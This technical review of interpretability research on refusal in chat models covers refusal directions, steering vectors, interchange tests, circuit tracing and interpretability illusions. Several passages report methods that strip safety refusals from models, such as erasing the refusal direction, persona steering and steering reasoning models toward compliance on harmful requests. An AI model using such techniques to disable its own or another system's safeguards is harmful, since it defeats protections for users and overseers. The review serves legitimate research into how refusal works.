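Their transfer test is more informative. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The knowledge classifier may have learned to detect fictional names, which don't help with safety refusals. Its threshold may also transfer badly even if its direction transfers well. Either problem would lower accuracy, so accuracy alone can't identify the cause.

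In the last few layers, the two kinds of refusal separated sharply along a direction specific to knowledge refusals. Son and colleagues converted the final-layer directions into words. The part the directions shared promoted words like "sorry", while the difference between them separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about availability and uncertainty. The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason.

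The first half of this account needs more evidence. Every refused request in the dataset differs from its partner in whether the model is about to refuse, so we would expect a shared direction at the end of the prompt even if the two decisions came from separate processes that produce similar opening words. Adding the directions raised refusal of answerable requests, strongly in Llama and less in Gemma, but this shows only that the directions can control refusal. To test for a common decision, an experimenter could copy the shared component's natural value from a knowledge refusal into a matched safety control and check whether the model refuses.

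In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report that they used steering to change how a large Qwen3 model handled politically sensitive topics while it kept refusing harmful requests. This would be difficult if all refusals depended on one variable in the same way.

### What survives of the single-direction claim

The best-supported part of the 2024 claim is that adding or erasing one vector can greatly change refusal in many chat models. But other vectors can have similar effects, and the usual vector may represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture that depends on the prompts used to compute it.

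Whether the refusal direction is necessary for refusal depends on the model and on how widely the edit is applied. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from what a single layer writes to the residual stream. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. But Goel and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals in the same Llama model by erasure. Llama may therefore depend on a refusal direction that other layers can restore after a narrow edit.

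Another experiment on OLMo-3 shows how much the type of edit matters. Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction from the residual stream after one layer, instead of from the layer's own contribution, and refusal rose from 62 to 78 percent. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and no longer refused 17, and the changed replies were all coherent. Erasing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The refusal direction therefore affects this model's decisions, but refusal doesn't simply increase with the amount of the direction present.

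### What moves the refusal direction

If a refusal direction represents the decision, it should respond to whatever information the model uses to decide. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether that information includes broad moral content, such as whether an action is kind or dishonest, or only a narrower signal of harm. The main experiment, on OLMo-3, is one of the few interchange studies of safety refusal. It works as follows:

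1. Write pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. One pair asks for help with embezzling an employer's funds and with managing those funds honestly.
2. Compare activations on moral and neutral texts, and find the directions along which these differences vary most. The first $k$ of them span a moral subspace with $k$ dimensions.
3. Run one request and replace its activations with those from the other request in the pair, either completely or only within the moral subspace.
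4. At the control token just before the reply, measure how far the swap moves the projection on the refusal direction. Do the same for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

For each of these two outcomes, the transfer score is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of the swap within the first } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full swap}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the moral subspace contains everything in the swap that affects the outcome. The table gives the results for all 42 pairs.

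| Moral directions included | Transfer to refusal, with 95% interval | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Transfer to refusal stops growing after three directions are swapped, while transfer to judgement continues to rise. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Swapping only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, slightly more than swapping the entire 16-dimensional moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on perceived harm but not on most of the moral content that affects its judgements.

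The experiment supports the second part of this conclusion better than the first. If the harm direction alone transfers a third of the effect, about two thirds must come from something it doesn't capture. The model may represent harm along several directions, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk. The full swap may also carry differences in topic or wording between the paired requests. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace in the original 23 pairs, the subspace kept about half of its effect on refusal, although the remaining effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

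Even the contrast between refusal and judgement is uncertain. The 42 pairs combine the original 23 with 19 from a replication, and the new pairs were inconclusive by themselves. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap between the two columns at each $k$. The only gap of this kind reported with an interval is the difference in how much of each full effect the moral subspace transfers. That difference is 0.21, with an interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). Resolving it would take about 140 pairs, according to a calculation made before the experiment.

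Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the flat shape of the refusal curve. At 8 and 16 directions, the upper end of the refusal interval is below the estimate for judgement. But this comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the judgement estimates. All the runs share the one set of pairs used for those estimates, so the replication didn't test them again.

The experiment also measures only the projection onto the refusal direction, so it does not show whether the swaps would change an actual reply. OLMo-3 is a poor model for testing this, because it refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in a test with graded levels of harm. Projections can move for reasons unrelated to refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the written reasoning of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal projection shifted, but projections onto about one in five comparable random directions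 shifted at least as far.

### Different results for Llama and Qwen

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar swaps on two other models. In Llama, removing harmful content at layer 16 hardly moved the refusal projection, so swaps there came too late to be useful and the comparison uses layer 12. The table includes OLMo-3 at both layers.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement | Harm direction alone, transfer to refusal |
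|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace transferred most of the effect on both outcomes, so the model's refusal direction appears to respond to broad moral content. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions from 75 to 60 percent, while random edits of the same size left it near 75. Neither OLMo-3 nor Qwen showed a clear drop. Llama's loss may occur because refusal and moral judgement share a variable in that model, although it would count as an off-target effect in a steering experiment.

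The result for Qwen is inconclusive. Its refusal transfer of 0.54 (0.42 to 0.69) is above the 0.38 for harm alone. But with only 19 pairs, the 0.12 gap between judgement and refusal has an interval of −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero.

The comparison between models depends heavily on the choice of layer. In OLMo-3, the gap between judgement and refusal is 0.10 at layer 12, compared with 0.42 at layer 16. Llama still has much higher refusal transfer at the same depth, so the models seem to differ, but the large gap in OLMo-3 appears at only one layer. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the exact choice of layer 12 was discretionary.

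Llama's behaviour at layer 16 also resembles what Che and Li found for abstention in the same model, where installing abstention worked much better than removing it. In 36 pairs of borderline requests, swapping in harmful content raised the refusal projection by 0.142 (0.086 to 0.212), while swapping it out changed the projection by −0.014 (−0.084 to 0.052). At earlier layers, swapping it out lowered the projection. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal is settled before layer 16. Other tokens or components may already carry the decision by then, so removing the evidence of harm would no longer reverse it, although new evidence could still add to it.

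## The route a steering vector takes through the network

The swaps described so far mostly test whether an edit changes the model's own refusal variable. Mechanism transfer also depends on the route the edit's effect takes from the edited layer to the words of the reply, so an experimenter has to find out which components transmit it.

### Patching single connections

Attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs) all add their outputs to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier components. Activation patching can replace one of these outputs for every later component or for only one. Replacing it for only one patches a single connection, or edge, from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$.

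Take one run that shows a behaviour and one that lacks it. If $m^*$ is the outcome in the run that lacks it, and $m^*_{u\to v}$ is the outcome after $v$ receives $u$'s output from the other run, the effect of the edge is

$$\text{IE}(u,v) = m^*_{u\to v} - m^*$$

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every edge, and a model with 8 billion parameters can have hundreds of thousands of edges. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

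$$\text{IE}(u,v) \approx (u - u^*)^\top\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $u$ and $u^*$ are the sender's outputs in the two runs, and the derivative measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all edges.

The estimate can be far off when the response isn't a straight line. One of the earlier toy networks had the term $5\max(0, s-3)$, which rises by 5 when $s$ goes from 0 to 4. The gradient at $s = 0$ is 0, so the estimated change is 0. The gradient at $s = 4$ is 5, so the estimate from there is 20. Averaging the gradient over the path gives 1.25, and $4 \times 1.25$ is the correct 5. A refined version of attribution patching, called integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two runs.

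### Following a steered reply

Researchers usually apply these methods to two different prompts and a single next token. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged and affects an entire reply. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, adapted the method to this case and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They began with a difference-in-means refusal vector and proceeded as follows:

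1. Generate replies with and without steering, and keep the prompts on which steering turned an answer into a refusal or a refusal into an answer.
2. Feed the steered reply to both versions of the model, so that they see the same text at every position.
3. At each position, find the next token that each version ranks first. If the two tokens differ, take the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice as the outcome.
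4. Estimate each edge's contribution to this outcome by averaging gradients at ten steering strengths between zero and full strength.
5. Average over positions and prompts, then build a circuit from the edges with the highest scores.

They also ran the procedure with the unsteered reply as the shared text. To test a circuit $C$, they steered the model while holding every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

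$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m(M)$ is the outcome when steering can affect every edge, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the outcome when it can affect none. About 10 percent of the edges in Gemma, 11 percent in Llama and 8 percent in Qwen were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

Cheng and colleagues found and scored the circuits on the same sets of prompts, which could make the scores slightly too high. But circuits built from only one kind of prompt and reply mostly worked about as well, so overfitting is probably not a large problem.

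### Different vectors with similar circuits

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired replies more likely and the other to make the model prefer a desired reply to its opposite. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but for any two of their circuits, the larger contained about 90 percent of the smaller one's edges.

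This measure can overstate overlap when the circuits differ in size. If a Gemma circuit of 300 edges shares 270 of them with a circuit of 1,200, the overlap is 90 percent, although the shared edges make up only 22 percent of the two circuits' combined edges. The functional test is more convincing. Steering with one vector through the circuit found for another vector recovered most of the effect, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent.

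The vectors aren't fully independent, because both trained vectors learned partly from replies that Cheng and colleagues produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector. All three also act at the same layer and have to produce similar words, so we would expect their circuits to share the components that write those words. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would be a better control than a random circuit. If its circuit also overlapped with the refusal circuits by 90 percent, the overlap would be due to the layer and the method, not refusal.

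In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues could set between 85 and 96 percent of a vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance. The vectors may therefore agree in the coordinates that later layers are sensitive to and differ mainly in the rest, which would help explain why such different vectors can have similar effects.

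### Where attention looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separable things. Its query and key weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from there. Researchers call these the QK and OV circuits. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $x_j$ is the head's input at $j$ written as a row vector, the head's output at $i$ is

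$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The attention weights for each token add up to 1.

To see what steering adds to this output, suppose an experimenter adds $\alpha s$ to the activation $h_j$ at every token. The usual rescaling before the head divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight in $\gamma$. With $c_j = 1/\text{RMS}(h_j + \alpha s)$, the input becomes

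$$x_j = c_j\,(h_j \odot \gamma) + c_j\,\alpha\,(s \odot \gamma)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Substituting this into the formula for the head gives

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j\,(h_j\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j\Big)\,(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

Cheng and colleagues call $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$ the head's steering value vector. Its direction depends only on the steering vector and the head's weights, and the prompt affects only how much of it the head adds.

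They translated these vectors into words by checking which tokens each one would promote if it reached the output directly. For one Gemma head, the words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", even when the steering vector itself translated only into unrelated strings. Other heads are harder to interpret. One head's top 20 tokens include "malignant" but also "ciudad" and word fragments.

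Cheng and colleagues blocked these effects one at a time to find out which ones matter for behaviour. To freeze the attention patterns, for example, they ran the model without steering at each step, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. The table shows how often steering still made the models refuse harmless prompts. The last column also includes tests in which they steered the models away from refusal.

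| What they blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% | |
| Changes in attention patterns | 97% | 86% | 93% | 9% |
| All changes in attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45% |

Steering therefore works mainly by changing what attention heads copy and what MLPs compute, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend. The losses from blocking each route can't be read as shares of the total effect, because the routes interact and blocking either of two necessary steps can eliminate the same refusal.

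The small role of attention patterns may come partly from adding the vector at every token. If $c_j$ is about $c$ at every token, the factor $\sum_j A_{ij}c_j$ in the formula is about $c$ too, because the attention weights add up to 1. The head then adds about the same amount of the steering value vector whichever tokens it attends to. If the experimenter steered only token $k$, the amount would be proportional to $A_{ik}$, and freezing the attention patterns might weaken the steering effect much more. Information about harm in an ordinary request starts at particular words, so attention patterns could matter far more for natural refusal than for this kind of steering.

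### Comparing steered and natural refusal

Cheng and colleagues compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt. Their circuits therefore show how the vector produces its effect, but not whether a harmful request produces refusal by the same route. The circuits also leave out everything before the steered layer. The two runs are identical up to that point, but the model may recognise harm in those earlier layers.

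In the earlier toy network with the score $4h + 5\max(0, s-3) - 2$, a circuit containing only the connection from $s$ would be perfectly faithful to steering, even though the network doesn't use that connection for harmful requests.

Comparing steered and natural refusal directly requires two circuits in the same model. $C_S$ explains the difference between steered and unsteered runs, and $C_N$ explains the difference between harmful requests and matched harmless ones without steering. Each circuit must then be tested on the contrast that the other explains. $F_N$ is a circuit's faithfulness to natural refusal and $F_S$ is its faithfulness to steered refusal, both measured from the steered layer onward.

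| $F_N(C_S)$ | $F_S(C_N)$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Steered and natural refusal use largely the same route. |
| Low | High | Steering uses part of the natural route, and natural refusal also needs other parts. |
| High | Low | Natural refusal uses part of the steering route, and steering also needs other parts. |
| Low | Low | The routes are mostly separate. |

Both kinds of refusal produce similar words, so the last few layers would probably match anyway. An experimenter should therefore report the earlier layers separately and include the circuit of an unrelated steering vector as a control.

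Counting the components that two circuits share can't replace these tests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for natural refusal circuits in models with little or no safety training. They optimized the choice of MLP neurons so that the chosen neurons would produce refusals and the rest would produce harmful answers. When they repeated the search at a single training checkpoint, pairs of circuits shared on average only 26 percent of the neurons found in either, although each circuit could produce refusals by itself. Circuits for steered and natural refusal could differ just as much even if the mechanism were the same.

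SafeEvo's circuits may also be poor descriptions of natural refusal. Each contained less than 1 percent of the MLP neurons, and removing it eliminated nearly all refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons did not. But when Yu and colleagues kept the circuit and switched off the other MLP neurons, Mistral 7B refused 100 percent of harmful queries, compared with 15.6 percent for the intact model. The isolated circuit therefore doesn't reproduce the intact model's pattern of refusing some harmful queries and answering others. The test used only harmful queries, so a circuit that made the model refuse every query would also have scored 100 percent. The study did not involve steering.

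In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to making the missing comparison. They fine-tuned three base models to refuse, then both patched and steered them. Patching between harmful and harmless prompts showed which layers had the largest natural effect on refusal. In two of the models, they steered either at those layers or at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations.

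Steering lowered the success rate of jailbreaks more at the layers where the direction was largest than at the layers with the largest natural effect. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on written safety reasoning, the reductions were 18.8 and 5.8 points, respectively. In one version of Qwen3 8B, they were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

This could be because swaps tend to have large effects late in the network, where the natural effects peaked, whereas a vector added there has few layers left in which to act. That explanation is simpler than steering and natural refusal using different routes, though different routes remain possible. In Qwen, steering at the more effective layers also made accuracy on general-knowledge questions collapse, so damage to the model may explain some of the fall in jailbreak success. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a circuit found using one contrast on the other.

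### What researchers know about the natural route

Several studies have traced only how refusal arises without steering. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of harm-detecting heads between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, the swap accounted for 19.5 to 70.6 percent of the difference in what later "refusal heads" wrote along the refusal direction. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) locates one such link between recognising a topic and responding to it, but makes no claim about where the refusal direction originates.

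No single attention head seems to control the decision to refuse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports swapping the output of one head at a time at the last prompt token. Even the most effective swaps reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a longer part of the route. They ran a harmless prompt but replaced the outputs of selected attention layers with those from a matched harmful prompt. In a second run, a form of downstream rescue, they made the same replacement and also restored the original outputs of selected MLPs, most of them in later layers. They made all the edits at the position just before the reply. The table gives the number of refusals out of 100 harmless prompts.

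| Model | Written reasoning first | Unedited | Harmful attention outputs | Original MLP outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Yes | 23 | 21 | 24 |

In the first three models, natural attention outputs caused additional refusals. Restoring the MLPs removed most of these refusals, while restoring attention outputs at the same later layers removed far fewer. But this result was not very specific to the selected MLPs. On a graded refusal score, restoring them removed 64 to 82 percent of the effect in these models, while restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 30 to 74 percent.

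These results look similar to those of Cheng and colleagues, since both natural and steered refusal depend on attention outputs and MLPs. The similarity is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because apart from the residual stream, a transformer has no other kind of component that could transmit the effect. It would be stronger evidence if the same heads and MLPs mattered in both cases.

### Refusal and a compliant persona

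A vector can also change refusal by interfering with a late part of the route. In 2026, researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for a compliant persona, and Llama's refusal rate fell from 97 to 2 percent. Adding the refusal direction back at late layers restored some refusals, but adding it at early layers did not. Removing the persona direction only within a range of late layers returned refusal to its original level, while removing a random direction did not.

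The researchers conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal and stops the model from expressing it. The failure at early layers is only weak evidence for this, because a direction measured at one depth may mean little at another, and additions at late layers pass through fewer layers before affecting the reply. Removing the persona direction at late layers is a better test. Any effects it had on earlier layers remained, yet the model still refused, so those effects can't have destroyed the information the model needed to refuse.

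If this is right, the persona vector controls refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A circuit traced from this vector might show how the model expresses refusal but not how it decides whether to refuse.

### Written reasoning as a second route

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Steering can then affect the answer directly through the activations, or indirectly by changing the reasoning, which the model reads as it writes the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

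| Steering away from refusal | Written reasoning | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

When Yang and colleagues held the original reasoning fixed, steering reversed 39 percent of the refusals. When they kept the steered reasoning but switched off the steering, the reasoning reversed 48 percent. Steering therefore also acts through the reasoning text, and an analysis of activations during the final answer would miss much of the effect.

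They also conclude that the original reasoning makes steering less effective, since compliance rose from 39 to 70 percent when that reasoning was removed. This is plausible, but they did not test removing the reasoning without steering, which might by itself make the model refuse less often. The results also varied with the steered layer, and the table gives the highest rates, which may come from different layers.

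The last three rows of the table from Weng and colleagues fit the idea of a second route. In those rows, the swaps came after the reasoning and barely changed how often the models refused, perhaps because the reasoning text had already determined the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5's refusal rate changed just as little without reasoning.

Weng and colleagues also found that information about harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the activations did not strongly favour refusal words until just before the answer. Their measure compares words that open refusals with words that open compliant answers, and a model is unlikely to favour either in the middle of its reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model decides so late.

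Ordinary replies contain a shorter version of the same route. Once a steered model has written "I cannot", those words make further refusal more likely even without steering. Cheng and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered models the same text, so their circuits show how steering changes each next word given the words before it, but not how earlier steered words affect later ones.

### Carrying a refusal direction to another architecture

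If a refusal direction depended on the particular route that transformers use, it should be of little use in a model without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this with Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. They ran it and a transformer on the same prompts and looked for the rotation $Q$ that best aligned the two sets of activations:

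$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\;\lVert XQ - Y\rVert$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations on the same prompts. A rotation can only turn the first model's activation space, while a more flexible map could also stretch and reshape it until it contained the second model's refusal direction.

A harm classifier transferred from the transformer by a rotation worked almost as well in Falcon-Mamba as the model's own. On the hardest category of prompts, which was left out of the fitting, the transferred classifier scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. When the rotation was fitted on mismatched prompts, the transferred classifier scored 0.33.

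The refusal direction also had a causal effect when transported to another model. In six transfers between transformers and state-space models, removing the transported direction lowered refusal about as much as removing the target model's own direction, and far more than removing a random direction. Transfer was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and at the attention layers of Zamba2, which combines attention with a running state.

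These results are good evidence that different architectures learn similar representations of harm, but the rotation may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the prompts differ mainly in whether they are harmful, the best rotation will align that difference even if the two models have little else in common. Mismatching prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group would show whether the alignment depends on more than that difference.

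Bosco and Srinivasan also found that where they measured the direction mattered more than where they added it. A direction measured in what a layer writes to the residual stream controlled refusal, but one measured in the accumulated stream led to broken text. This held even in Llama 3.1 8B, where Goel and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusals by erasing a direction from the accumulated stream. The finding may therefore apply only to Bosco and Srinivasan's edit, which adds the direction to protect a model against jailbreaks.

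Even completely successful transport would not show which route a steering vector takes through the network. Falcon-Mamba has neither attention heads nor MLPs, so a vector can't reach its output by the route that Cheng and colleagues traced in transformers. Two models can evidently have matching refusal directions but turn them into refusals through different components. Likewise, a steering vector could match the natural refusal direction within a single model but produce refusals by a different route.

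## How an interchange test can itself mislead

An interchange intervention sets the value along a direction to one the model produced, which rules out the simplest kind of magnitude effect. But the full edited activation may still be one that no input produces, in which case the swap can change refusal through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### A direction that works by accident

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has three coordinates:

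- The first is 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it.
- The second is 0 on every request, but the model would refuse if it rose above 0.5.
- The third is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when it is above 0.5.

A harmful request therefore gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 0). Only the third coordinate causes refusals on ordinary inputs. Now take the diagonal of the first two coordinates, $\hat v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. Its value is $\sqrt 2$ on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Copying the harmful value into a harmless request gives

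$$h' = (0,0,0) + \sqrt 2\,\hat v = (1, 1, 0)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model refuses. Copying either coordinate alone would do nothing, because no layer uses the first and the second is the same for both requests. The diagonal works only because it combines the first coordinate's information about harm with the second's influence on refusal.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Checking whether the value along the direction is in its natural range would not reveal the problem, because $\sqrt 2$ is its usual value on harmful requests. The unnatural value is in the second coordinate, which is never 1 on an unedited input.

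The three tests from earlier don't reliably catch this. The diagonal scores 1 on installation. It scores 0 on removal, because removal changes the harmful activation to (1, −1, 1) and the third coordinate still makes the model refuse. If an upstream edit sets all three coordinates to 0, restoring the diagonal's value brings the refusal back, so rescue scores 1. A redundant variable gives the same pattern, so an experimenter could easily mistake the diagonal for one.

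Even removal can succeed if the model instead refuses when the sum of the second and third coordinates is above 0.5. Removal lowers that sum from 1 to 0, so the model answers. The diagonal then scores 1 on all three tests.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Some attention heads write this signal to the residual stream, and later heads use it to pick the other name.

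The researchers used distributed alignment search to train two directions for the signal, one in the hidden layer of an MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task and the other in the residual stream just after that MLP. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

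| What they copied | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden space can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names. In the residual stream no part is strictly disconnected, so they instead removed the part that three of the later heads could not use.

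In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The obvious direction for $x$ is the third coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a source of 5 into a base of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But any change in $h_2$ and $h_3$ that cancels in the output also counts as disconnected. Removing that part from the third coordinate's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this remainder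 raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that the network uses.

The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and the remainder is shorter. With rescaling, the swap gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but they expect this to make the loss larger. The misleading diagonal does no worse than the third coordinate in either version. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 percent of its effect, compared with 20 percent for the third coordinate. With rescaling, it keeps all of its effect. Because the network has only one output, every remainder points along (0, 2, 1), so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. This toy network is therefore poor evidence about how the test performs in a transformer.

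Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything. They add that a fractional measure can look impressive even when the model's answers haven't changed. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently supplies half of it matters. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues say invites overfitting.

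Both groups think the MLP carries little or none of the name-position signal. The best evidence is that copying its entire activation, which would include any signal stored there, didn't help. An experimenter who saw only the 46.7 percent could easily have concluded that the MLP does carry the signal, and a graded refusal score could mislead in the same way. I think much of the disagreement about the word "illusion" comes from mixing two claims. The network does respond to the swap, but that response is weak evidence about what it does without one.

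Copying the entire activation is a less useful check in the residual stream. In the opening example, copying all three coordinates makes the model refuse because it includes the third, so the refusal provides no evidence about the diagonal.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Even a rotation, which is a fairly restricted alignment map, can mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under certain conditions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers.

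The conditions are fairly mild for language models. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different activations for different inputs, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to give each variable its own place in the right order, and it must solve the task.

The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and set a chosen coordinate to the value the causal model assigns to that input. After a swap, it can send the result to an activation that produces the required output. A causal model in which refusal depends on recognised harm would pass the test, and so would one with an absurd intermediate variable, if both predict the same replies.

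Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the task with two names, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. They also followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through its training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but their most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely.

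The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. A similar test for refusal would fit the map on some categories of harm and evaluate it on others. Sutter and colleagues see generalisation as an important part of the answer, but they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, a later paper from an overlapping group, shows that linear maps can also find variables the model doesn't use, and that these can pass a test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues start from the fact that a linear map can measure an activation along one direction, $r$, and edit it along another, $w$:

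$$h' = h_b + \big(r^\top h_s - r^\top h_b\big)\,w,\qquad r^\top w = 1$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. With a rotation and a single coordinate, $r$ and $w$ must be the same vector. Without that restriction, $r$ can separate two groups of inputs while $w$ includes a direction that changes the output. If the model normally processes these two directions independently, the result is a parasite feature.

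They prove that a linear map can find such a feature under three conditions. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs with a clear gap. A second direction must reliably determine the output once the activation is past a threshold on either side. The gap must also be large enough, compared with the spread inside each group, that the map can amplify differences between groups until they change the output while differences within a group stay too small to change it.

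Suppose the groups are centred at −1 and 1 on the first direction, and every input lies within 0.1 of its group's centre. Changing the output takes a shift of 5 along the second direction. A map that triples the difference measured on the first direction and applies it along the second shifts the activation by at least 5.4 for a swap between groups, and by at most 0.6 for a swap within one. The map therefore passes the interchange test perfectly, even if the two directions are perpendicular and represent unrelated things.

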